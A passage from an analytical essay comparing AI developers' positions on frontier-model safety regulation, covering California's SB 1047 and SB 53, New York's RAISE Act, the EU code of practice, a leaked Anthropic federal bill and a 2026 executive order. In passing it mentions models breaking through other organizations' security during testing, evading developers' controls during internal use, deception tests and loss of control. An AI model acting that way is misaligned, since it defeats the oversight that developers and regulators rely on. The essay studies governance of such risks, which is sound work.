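Under Google's plan, the developer would sign a statement that it had followed its own framework and applied appropriate standards, and then release the model. Federal security agencies might have had early access to the model, but Google does not propose giving them the power to refuse permission for its release. Pielemeier and colleagues read FARO's role as certification, not a discretionary power to block a model.

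A much stronger proposal came from inside the same company three weeks later, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a personal essay calling for a similar body with a majority of independent members on its board. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass them before entering the American market. Testers would look for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) reports that the body would write the tests itself, including the benchmarks that determine which models count as frontier.

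Hassabis's plan is the clearest counterexample to the idea that developers won't accept safety limits set by outsiders. An independent body would decide whether a model passes, and a failing model could not be sold. But he doesn't specify the pass mark, and testing would become compulsory only after someone decides that the voluntary stage has worked. He also proposed the plan in a personal essay, which can't be counted as Google's corporate position.

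The formal plans of Anthropic and OpenAI differ widely on who may stop an American company from releasing a model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind "basically agree on a rough regulatory framework", including bodies that can limit access to dangerous systems, which fairly describes the three executives' public essays.

Meta rejects review before release altogether. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Zuckerberg argues that delaying a model "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. He proposes that companies give the government technical staff and partly trained models while training is under way. Officials might then learn about a dangerous capability earlier than under any of the other plans, but they would have no power to act on it. Zuckerberg does not mention outside audits. His objection to binding duties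 before release would apply to vague duties as much as to exact ones.

Microsoft's 2023 blueprint went furthest in the other direction, proposing a new regulator to license highly capable models before release, along with the data centers that train them. Operators of critical infrastructure would need "safety brakes" to disengage a system that misbehaved. The blueprint may not reflect Microsoft's current position, since the company favored voluntary risk management in its March 2025 comments. Pielemeier and colleagues report a newer complaint from its president, Brad Smith, who called the present patchwork "regulation without transparent or complete rules." Smith was objecting to vague government power, as Baker and Raskolnikov expect large corporations to do, but his complaint doesn't show whether Microsoft still wants licensing.

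### OpenAI's September shift

OpenAI asked for more as the year went on. In July, its global affairs chief, Lehane, wanted state laws limited to three elements: a published framework with risk assessments, incident reporting and independent audits. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) warned against "policy creep" and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

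Eight weeks later, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, including one that sets up a process for approving independent organizations to assess AI risks. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company still preferred that Congress require such assessments, but that California could help until it did. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of the bills and said it had changed its position because of a recent jump in AI capabilities.

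Lehane also called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. The June blueprint already included much of this, such as required audits and evaluations. The new requests mainly concerned alignment. Under them, developers would have to monitor their models for misaligned behavior and "demonstrate that effective safeguards are in place". If a model broke through another organization's security during testing and gained access to protected systems or data, the developer would have to notify that organization promptly in writing.

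The notification duty specifies the event that triggers it, but "prompt" sets no deadline. The monitoring duty would require a developer to show that its safeguards work, which takes more than paperwork. Lehane does not explain who would decide whether the safeguards work or what would happen if they didn't. He also wants governments to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop", which is closer to a safety threshold than anything OpenAI asked for in June. But he does not say where the bars should be set or who would enforce them, and he still recommends the June blueprint, under which CAISI cannot block a release.

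OpenAI does describe one definite barrier. It introduced a "mandatory alignment-evaluation gate" for its Astra model, which meant that it had to assess the model's alignment before more of its own staff could use it. Lehane mentions the gate as one of OpenAI's internal safeguards, and only OpenAI makes it mandatory. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* wrongly lists such gates among the requirements that OpenAI wanted Congress to impose. If Congress did require the gate, developers would have to check a model's alignment before using it widely inside the company. CAISI's evaluation would come later, before public release.

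The Next Web also argues that a well-resourced developer already does everything on OpenAI's list, so the law would mainly burden smaller companies. The first claim is plausible, which makes the September statement limited evidence that OpenAI would accept new costs. The second is weaker, because Lehane wants the requirements to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. A company approaching that level would still face a large new expense. Whether this protected the incumbents would depend on where lawmakers set the threshold, which OpenAI again does not specify.

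OpenAI followed the statement with support for specific legislation on September 15, when Lehane backed the independent-audit provision of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* describes this as the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. OpenAI had already proposed such a requirement in its June blueprint, but endorsing a bill before Congress commits the company more firmly.

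### Penalties, lawsuits and state law

Anthropic's proposed fines would change developers' incentives more than any of the reporting deadlines it proposes. The state laws cap the fine for a first violation at $1 million, whereas Anthropic wants fines that grow with a company's global revenue. It suggests no percentage, but at 1 percent, a company with $50 billion in revenue would face a $500 million fine. In the earlier example, a fine that large would make proper testing the more profitable choice, even under vague wording. The fines would apply to companies that skipped evaluations, published no framework or failed to report incidents. Anthropic lists a fine for releasing a model with inadequate safeguards only as an option.

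OpenAI asks for "meaningful accountability mechanisms" and leaves the size of any penalties to lawmakers. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the blueprint overall, thinks that million-dollar fines are useless at this scale and that even billion-dollar fines probably need to be combined with a power to force compliance. Google names no penalties, although the bodies it cites as models for FARO can enforce binding rules on their members. Thomas, who proposed a self-regulatory organization for AI in April, before Google did, calls enforcement the "least developed" part of such plans. Supporters of these plans agree that a body should set standards but have not said who would check compliance or what would happen if a developer contested a finding.

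Both OpenAI and Anthropic would leave developers open to lawsuits. Anthropic does not want compliance with federal law to give a company immunity or even a presumption in its favor under state law, and OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors". OpenAI's position has clearly changed since March 2025, when it asked for protection from liability in return for voluntary cooperation. The change is hard to explain if the company's main aim is weaker enforcement. However, Khan calls OpenAI's position "a stance rather than a standard". OpenAI would preserve accountability for "severe harms" but leave courts to decide, after the harm, how careful a company must be, who may sue, and whether following the federal rules counts as evidence of care.

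OpenAI previously asked for preemption of state laws without federal duties to replace them, and now accepts federal duties in exchange. Under the blueprint, a comprehensive federal framework would preempt state laws on frontier safety once it was "in place", but developers would not have to submit their models until CAISI had "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". Congress could therefore displace California's law years before CAISI was ready. Khan considers this gap the most serious practical risk in the blueprint, because preemption takes effect immediately and the methods for measuring risk still have to be invented.

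Anthropic opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures in its own plan. Even then, it wants federal law to displace state law only on the specific functions that Congress takes over, with courts resolving any ambiguity in favor of the states. Google, which explicitly asked for preemption in 2025, now writes that the federal government should "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security.

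### Is immature measurement a good enough reason?

All three companies say they leave the safety threshold open because nobody yet knows how to measure what it would limit. Anthropic calls the evaluation of frontier AI a "young" discipline. OpenAI is most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their own successors, and notes that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress toward it. Walker told Frazier that the industry has no consensus on "what does good look like", and that a standard written into law can be stuck there for years while new models appear every few months.

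The companies are partly right, because recursive self-improvement and loss of control have no accepted measurements. Khan, who is critical of OpenAI's plan, agrees on this point. Putting a number in a statute would not create a way to measure them. If Congress set a limit on something no one could measure, developers and regulators would argue about how to measure it instead of about the limit, and a dangerous model could pass a poor test and be certified as safe.

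But Khan replies that the undefined terms determine "whether anything is enforceable", so a law that doesn't define them may look complete and do very little. Leaving them undefined also gives power to whoever defines them later. OpenAI wants CAISI to write the methods for measuring self-improvement, but CAISI would work with developers and use data they supply. Khan argues that a neutral law based on benchmarks written by industry is "in effect, an industry regime". She doesn't want to exclude companies, which have most of the expertise. She recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them, and keep the final decision about their content.

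Anthropic's change of position also weakens the argument from the immaturity of the science. In 2025 the company argued for a minimal law because the science was at an early stage. In 2026 it still thought the science was young, but it concluded that capabilities were advancing too fast to wait, so it proposed a broad threshold, an outside evaluator to apply it, and an agency that could act on the result. Immature measurement is a good reason to write a safety threshold as a principle, but not to omit the threshold or let the developer apply it.

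The companies already rely on imperfect measurements for other purposes. Google criticizes counting training operations but uses the count until someone develops a better test. Lawmakers could likewise adopt a provisional safety limit and revise it every year, as Anthropic suggests for its coverage criteria. OpenAI's gate for Astra shows that the company considers alignment evaluations useful enough to govern internal access.

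These comparisons have limits. A wrong coverage threshold makes a company file unnecessary reports or lets it skip some it should have filed, while a wrong safety limit could keep a useful model off the market or give a dangerous one official approval. An internal gate can also rely on the judgment of staff who know the model and can quickly change the test, whereas a legal limit has to hold up when a company challenges it in court. These differences are a reason to begin with expert judgment and a broad threshold, but they don't justify leaving the exact standard open indefinitely.

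Thomas explains how that could happen under a body like FARO. Without outside pressure, its members would do best to write one set of rules that satisfied the statute and then stop. He would let the supervising agency request a rule on a subject by a fixed date, and impose its own rule if the industry's answer was inadequate. A company whose only objection is that the science isn't ready should be able to accept such a deadline, especially if the agency could extend it when research fell behind. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all expect standards to improve, but none of their June plans sets a date by which anyone must decide how safe a model has to be.

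## Positions taken on actual bills and codes

Companies responding to an actual bill must accept or reject specific wording, including clauses they would never have proposed themselves. Developers have faced several such bills and codes since 2024, and Anthropic has since drafted one itself. The table covers the five that drew the clearest opposition.

| Text | Disputed clause | How specific it was | In favor | Against, or seeking changes |
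|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | Broad | Elon Musk of xAI; Anthropic leaned in favor after amendments | OpenAI, Google, Meta |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Assess listed risks, set limits on them and bring in outside evaluators | Detailed on procedure, but companies set the limits | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon; xAI for the safety chapter only | Meta |
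| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Exact on deadlines, but companies write the framework | Anthropic; Meta mildly, after passage | OpenAI |
| New York RAISE Act, as first passed (2025) | Do not release a model that creates an unreasonable risk | Broad | OpenAI and Anthropic, but only after amendments | Trade groups representing Google, Meta and Microsoft |
| Massachusetts proposal (2026) | Undergo an outside evaluation every 120 days | Exact on timing, open on method | Anthropic | OpenAI, Google |

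### SB 1047 and its broad central duty

SB 1047 is the hardest case for the idea that developers want broad principles, because its central duty was a broad principle and most of them resisted it. The duty's wording changed twice. An early version, which California Senate staff analyzed, relied on a "positive safety determination", in which a developer concluded that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or came close to having one. By summer 2024, the bill called for enough testing to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. In August, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*, legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care".

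All three wordings are principles, but the last, "reasonable care", is the easiest to satisfy. A developer that has taken every sensible precaution has taken reasonable care, but it may still be unable to give reasonable assurance, because nobody knows how to rule out every misuse of a model.

The main companies resisted to different degrees. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Google was listed as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed. A Microsoft lobbyist told The Nation (2024) that the company was officially neutral but preferred a national law. Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, endorsed the bill.

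### Anthropic's case for punishing outcomes

Anthropic gave the most detailed reasons. In July 2024, it told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill but would if legislators adopted all its proposed amendments (Anthropic, 2024). It objected above all to "pre-harm enforcement". The version of the bill at that time would have let California seek large penalties from a developer whose testing fell short, even if nobody had been hurt. It would also have created an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to write guidance that developers had to consider.

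Anthropic expected officials to be wrong about which practices prevent catastrophes, and cited its own difficulties as evidence. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's safety framework, yet they found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic wanted the law to let companies experiment and to hold them responsible if a catastrophe happened.

Its alternative had three parts:

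- A developer whose model cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but the company would decide what went into it.
- Before any harm, the state could act only if a developer failed to publish or implement its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.
- After a catastrophe, a court would consider the quality of the protocol in deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. If a defect in the protocol had materially contributed to the disaster, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

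Anthropic defended the third part by contrasting AI with laptops. A laptop manufacturer can't stop a terrorist from using its product to plan an attack, so courts don't hold it responsible. But an AI developer can train a model to refuse to help, so Anthropic thought developers had a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it.

This proposal doesn't look like an attempt to escape all consequences, because damages for a catastrophe could be thousands of times larger than the fines in the later state laws, and Anthropic offered to share liability for its customers' actions. Google asked for the opposite in its March 2025 comments. Anthropic's liability rule also resembles the one Calfee and Craswell modeled, under which uncertainty can make a company too careful.

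But liability after the event is a poor deterrent when a disaster would cost more than the company could pay. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It prevents $100 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth having. But a developer with only $20 billion to lose would save just $20 million a year in expected damages, so it would be better off financially without the safeguard. Enforcement before any harm occurs can correct this, because the developer can afford the fine. A catastrophe may also destroy the evidence of what went wrong, or leave nobody able to sue.

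Anthropic's letter also shows that it did not simply prefer vague law. The company complained that the new agency's mandate was "broad yet vague" and asked legislators to delete a vague catch-all from the definition of critical harm. It wanted a "more objective and predictable" test, under which a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result if it spends $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater. It also preferred an exact deadline for reporting incidents, but wanted 15 days instead of 72 hours.

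So Anthropic wanted broad wording in the provisions it would interpret itself and exact wording in those that officials would interpret. One of its smaller requests fits the adaptability argument better. The bill called for developers to describe their tests, before training began, in enough detail for others to reproduce them. Anthropic pointed out that training can last several months, so a developer could not sensibly decide on every test in advance.

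### What the amendments changed

Legislators accepted many of these requests in August. They dropped the proposed Frontier Model Division and gave some of its work to an existing state agency. They also removed the threat of perjury charges over safety statements and adopted a $10 million threshold for modified open-source models. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which the bill's supporters published, the amended bill no longer listed full shutdown or deletion of a model among the remedies a court could order.

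Anthropic (2024) then came close to endorsing the bill, writing to Governor Newsom that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain of this. The remaining burdens included the 72-hour deadline, whistleblower protections that Anthropic considered too broad, and a duty on cloud providers to identify large customers.

Anthropic also worried about how auditors would apply the amended bill. The bill required yearly audits of compliance with all its provisions, including the duty of reasonable care, and let a state agency set binding requirements for auditors. Auditors would therefore have had to judge whether a developer was being careful enough, even if nothing had gone wrong yet. Anthropic thought this could produce well-defined standards if the state handled it well, but feared that the ambiguous language would lead to unnecessary enforcement.

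In the letter, Anthropic also presented the case for flexibility as temporary. It expected that a prescriptive framework, like those for aircraft and cars, might make sense "in as little as 2-3 years", once the industry had established its best practices. Two years had passed by August 2026, and the safety threshold in Anthropic's June plan was still a broad phrase.

### Specificity, liability or jurisdiction

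OpenAI's objection was almost entirely about jurisdiction. OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that frontier models raise national security questions, which federal agencies have the expertise to handle. It argued that states competing for the same few specialists would weaken the federal effort. It also warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

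Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is slightly unfair, because OpenAI objected to giving enforcement powers to the state's attorney general and a new board. But it never argued that "reasonable care" was too broad or that any other duty was too specific.

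If jurisdiction had been its only concern, OpenAI should have been willing to accept a similar duty from Congress. The three federal bills it told Wiener it supported would have backed the government's AI Safety Institute, computing resources for researchers, and AI education, but none placed a safety duty on developers. Seven months later, the company asked the Trump administration for a purely voluntary arrangement. Asking for federal regulation therefore put little burden on OpenAI then, although it did accept federal duties in 2026.

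Liability mattered more to the trade groups. In September the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) led a coalition that urged Newsom to veto the bill for "imposing untenable liability risks regardless of culpability" and "demanding unrealistic guarantees". The coalition also opposed the shutdown requirements and the checks on cloud customers. Legislators had already replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which falls well short of a guarantee and does depend on culpability. The coalition was evidently not satisfied, so the wording of the central duty can't have been its main concern.

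The clearest complaint about vagueness came from smaller companies. Local News Matters quotes a letter in which more than 130 startup founders and the investment firm Y Combinator warned that "vague language" could "kill California tech". In the letters it quotes, Google and Meta focused on the harm to California as a place to develop AI. This difference fits Schuett and colleagues' assumption that large developers can cope with legal uncertainty. The startups' complaint is a little odd, though, since the bill was aimed at models that cost over $100 million to train.

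The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), passed the Assembly on August 28 and the Senate a day later, and Newsom vetoed it a month after that. Little of the opposition arose because the bill was too specific. Anthropic objected to detailed official guidance, but it objected equally to unclear powers. Anthropic and the trade groups both feared that outsiders would decide, with serious penalties available, whether a developer had been careful enough. Black's enforcement paradox predicts this reaction.

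### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 avoided that problem by having each developer write the standard it must meet. A California Senate press release from Wiener's office said the bill codified voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. The bill also resembles what Anthropic had asked for a year earlier, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. But it leaves out the other half of Anthropic's proposal, which was liability when a developer's weak framework helps cause a catastrophe.

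Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, praising its use of disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That phrase suits some of SB 1047's provisions, such as the shutdown requirement, but fits poorly with its main duty, which was to take reasonable care. Anthropic acknowledged that the new bill would formalize what it and its competitors already did. It argued that competition might otherwise tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure, and that a law binding all of them would remove the temptation. This motive of mutual commitment can explain why a company would want a binding law that requires nothing new of it.

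Anthropic also wanted SB 53 to be more specific. It thought the bill should require developers to give more detail about their tests and safeguards, and let regulators update the rules as the technology changed. A company that only wanted to keep its promises vague would have had no reason to ask for either.

In August 2025, OpenAI urged Newsom to treat a developer as compliant with state law if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI or had signed a parallel framework such as the European code (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI had already signed the code and committed to working with CAISI, so it would have had nothing further to do in California under either condition.

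The two alternatives OpenAI wanted California to accept, the European code and a federal agreement, differ greatly. The European code is in several respects more demanding than SB 53, so OpenAI was not simply looking for the weakest law. But OpenAI did not say what a federal agreement would have to contain at a minimum, and a developer could have chosen that route instead. OpenAI also wanted the state to spare smaller developers from duplicative rules, which counts against the theory that it hoped to burden them.

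Legislators weakened SB 53 late in the session. An earlier analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes whistleblower protections for contractors as well as employees, and a civil penalty of unspecified size. By September, the committee recorded, legislators had dropped contractors from those protections and settled on the $1 million maximum. They had also decided that assessments of models used only inside a company would go to the state's Office of Emergency Services in confidential summaries, not to the public. A model might first evade its developer's controls during internal use, so outsiders lose information about one of the situations that matter most for alignment. The changes reduced what outsiders could learn and what a violation would cost, but they didn't make any duty vaguer.

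Even after the amendments, two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it further. By then the bill relied on frameworks that companies wrote themselves, set a low maximum fine and put no limit on risk. It is hard to see what more flexibility they could have wanted, apart from having no binding state law. After the legislature passed the bill, Meta itself called it a step in the right direction.

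New York's RAISE Act changed more before becoming law. The version the legislature first passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. This was a broad safety threshold, and the maximum fines were ten times those in the final law. Trade groups representing the large developers opposed the bill. Anthropic took no formal position, but its co-founder Jack Clark criticized the bill's breadth and thought the fines could endanger smaller companies.

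Governor Hochul's amendments removed the prohibition, which was the broadest duty in the bill, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. Their reaction could reflect a preference for writing their own standards, or simply a wish to avoid a ban on releases, but not a preference for broad principles.

### Audits in Illinois and evaluations in Massachusetts

Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly outside audit, but the audit is procedural, so the company's own standard still applies. OpenAI accepted this readily, and in July 2026 Lehane described the law as adding verification to the disclosure that California had begun. In 2024, by contrast, Anthropic had worried about auditors who would judge "reasonable care". The difference between the two kinds of audit explains the friendlier reception at least as well as any change in attitude toward regulation.

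In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate passed a proposal, as part of a larger economic development bill, that would have outside organizations evaluate a model's dangers every 120 days. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Split as Massachusetts Pushes Nation's Toughest AI Safety Rules* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, these organizations would apply their own guidelines, and their findings would be public. The state could not use the findings to halt a model's development. In August the proposal still needed approval from the House and the governor.

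The schedule is a rule, but the content of each evaluation is left open, as it is in a broad principle. Here the evaluator, not the developer, decides what to test. Under SB 53, a developer can decide that 20 questions about biological weapons are enough, whereas an evaluator in Massachusetts could ask 2,000, retrain the model to remove its refusals, and publish the conclusion that the company's safeguards don't work.

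The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic favored a requirement to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risk, while OpenAI and Google did not. If all three companies cared equally about controlling the content of their duties, they should have reacted alike. Anthropic was willing to give up some of that control and to accept a fixed interval for outside evaluations, which its own June plan had not proposed.

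OpenAI's resistance has more than one possible explanation. Lehane's July warning against technical reviews by states fits this proposal poorly, because private specialists would do the evaluating and state officials would not have to judge the results. But separate evaluation schedules in several states could create a lot of duplicate work. Three evaluations a year in each of ten states would mean thirty. OpenAI accepted outside testing in its June blueprint, and its September endorsement of California's bill on independent assessors suggests that its objection to a state role was not firm.

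### The European code

The EU's AI Act gives developers a broad duty to assess and reduce risks, and the code of practice describes in detail how to meet it. Signing the code is optional. A company that signs can use the code to show that it complies with the act, but one that refuses must still comply and show it some other way.

Independent experts appointed by the European Commission's AI Office wrote the code over about eight months, with comments from around a thousand participants. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version in July 2025.

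| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory must assess | The first draft listed six, including large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research | Four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |
| Safety and security commitments | 16 in the third draft | 10 |
| Outside evaluation | Independent assessors before release, with an exception by the third draft for sufficiently similar models | Still expected, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator |
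| Acceptable level of risk | The developer defines it | The developer defines it, and commits not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable |

The experts moved discrimination to a set of further risks for companies to consider, which gave signatories fewer fixed subjects to cover and more discretion about the rest but did not make the code vaguer. The exceptions for outside evaluation are more significant, because a shortage of qualified evaluators could excuse a developer from the most independent check in the code, although the developer must search for one before claiming that none was available.

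Companies pressed for changes during drafting. In February 2025, Google's Kent Walker called the draft a step in the wrong direction and objected that outside testing of models and some copyright provisions went beyond the AI Act. Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, considered its requirements unworkable. Their complaints were about extra obligations, which both specific and broad texts can create.

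OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed the final version, though Google had reservations about copyright, slow approvals and the exposure of trade secrets. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticized the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign. Kaplan said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the act.

Meta kept the act's broad duty and rejected the code's detail, but that may not reflect a preference for principles over rules. Its second reason for refusing is more believable than its concern about legal uncertainty, which a less detailed text wouldn't obviously reduce. By refusing, Meta could argue that the act required less of it than the code would.

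The signatures are some of the better evidence against the general claim that developers prefer broad duties. Five large companies could have relied on a broad duty but chose to sign a long code that told them how to fulfill it. The size of the penalties probably helps explain why. The European Union can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue, which is $300 million for a company that earns $10 billion. A fine that large gives a company reason to accept some unwelcome detail in return for clarity, as Baker and Raskolnikov predict. But the code let the companies decide how much risk was acceptable, so they didn't have to accept an external safety threshold to get that clarity.

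### Anthropic's leaked federal bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The June plan had listed several options for lawmakers on the most contentious points, and the draft showed which options the company's staff had written into the bill.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The Commerce Department could stop the release or use of a model only by petitioning a federal court. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators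 would examine developers' models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the department. The bill would preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

This text is far more specific than SB 1047, and many of its specific terms limit the government. If an evaluator found that a model would let a criminal group shut down a region's hospitals, with expected losses of $600 million and 30 deaths, the department could not use this power, because both figures fall below the thresholds. If 300 deaths were expected but no attack seemed likely for a year, the developer could argue that the danger was not imminent. An exact threshold for official action can protect a developer as a vague duty does, by making a case against the developer harder to win.

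*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to LawAI, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that would preempt state AI laws. Anthropic's draft would preempt much the same laws, but Hashim found that it offered less in exchange.

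He first criticized how the draft treats evaluators. The FRONTIER Act sets standards for them, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves and take payment from the developer, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available". The draft omitted the protections against lenient evaluators that Anthropic had suggested in June.

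The court procedure was also weaker than in the June plan, because Commerce could not rely on an evaluator's finding and would have to make its own detailed case. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Because the draft also barred state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk, he thought it probably made a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

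Hashim's objection that the draft was too rigid is the most relevant to why developers want flexible law. Commerce would have had no power to set standards for evaluators or define what makes a model safe, so only Congress could have strengthened the rules. Anthropic had argued since 2024 that regulation must adapt to the technology, and had asked California to let regulators update its rules. If adaptability had been Anthropic's overriding concern, it would not have left out a way to update the rules. Hashim did think the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that automate AI research.

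Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional offices had wanted to see Anthropic's ideas in the form of a bill, and that the draft did not include everything the company hoped would become law. He promised to revise the preemption wording to make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model.

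He was less definite about the power to block models. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can over urgent workplace or chemical dangers, but also to guard against abuse of a substantial power. He agreed that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said the damage and casualty figures came directly from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them. California, however, uses those figures to define the catastrophic risks that developers must assess and disclose. Using them to decide when a government may intervene is different, because an official would then have to prove that a disaster of that size is close.

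Mowshowitz thought the comparison with workplace safety weakened Cimino's argument. There, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has had a chance to respond, and the dangers are ordinary in scale. For frontier AI, where a mistake could be irreversible, he wanted officials to be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. He accepted that a government might abuse this power or the threat of it. Hashim, too, connected the draft to the executive branch's recent treatment of Anthropic, and quoted Mowshowitz's judgment that the company was "more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone.

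That fear may be sincere, since a careful developer that has experienced arbitrary enforcement has good reason to want a judge involved. But the fear doesn't explain the lack of standards for evaluators, because such standards would constrain developers and their auditors without giving officials power over a particular release.

The draft may not represent the considered view of Anthropic's leaders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reported in December that Dario Amodei had not read it and thought his staff had gone beyond their task. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) had outlined a more ambitious law in November. That law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place outside evaluators inside companies, limit how fast AI systems may improve their successors, and pace the development of the most capable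 models. The outline is recent and consists of principles, and the June plan was also stronger than the bill Anthropic's staff made from it, so the wording of the next draft will be better evidence of what the company will accept.

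## The 2026 federal release restrictions and the industry's response

Anthropic had a recent reason to fear arbitrary enforcement. In June 2026, four months before its draft bill leaked, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Under the state laws, companies decide most of what the text leaves open. In these two cases, federal officials interpreted the vague law, and developers had to react to their interpretation.

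### A voluntary review with a classified threshold

After Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities, the White House drafted an order on reviewing such models before release. It invited the leaders of five large companies to a signing ceremony in May but called it off about three hours beforehand. Lawfare reported that some executives were already flying to Washington. SiliconANGLE's *Trump delays AI executive order after tech industry pushback* (2026), citing Politico, named Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks as opponents of the draft and OpenAI as a supporter. Sacks reportedly told President Trump that voluntary vetting would work like licensing and slow releases. According to Fortune (2026), he also feared that a later administration could easily make the vetting mandatory.

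Trump signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, on June 2. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom developers and officials choose together. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Another law firm, Pillsbury, notes that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the threshold.

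The threshold could therefore be an exact rule that the public cannot read, like the hidden rules of thumb that Black described in financial regulation. Secrecy is partly justified, because a published threshold might help a developer train a model to score just below it. But a company that doesn't know the threshold can't plan a release around it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, nevertheless welcomed the order as "an important step toward advancing innovation", in a statement quoted by VKTR.

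### The June 12 directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was sold to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to block access by all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

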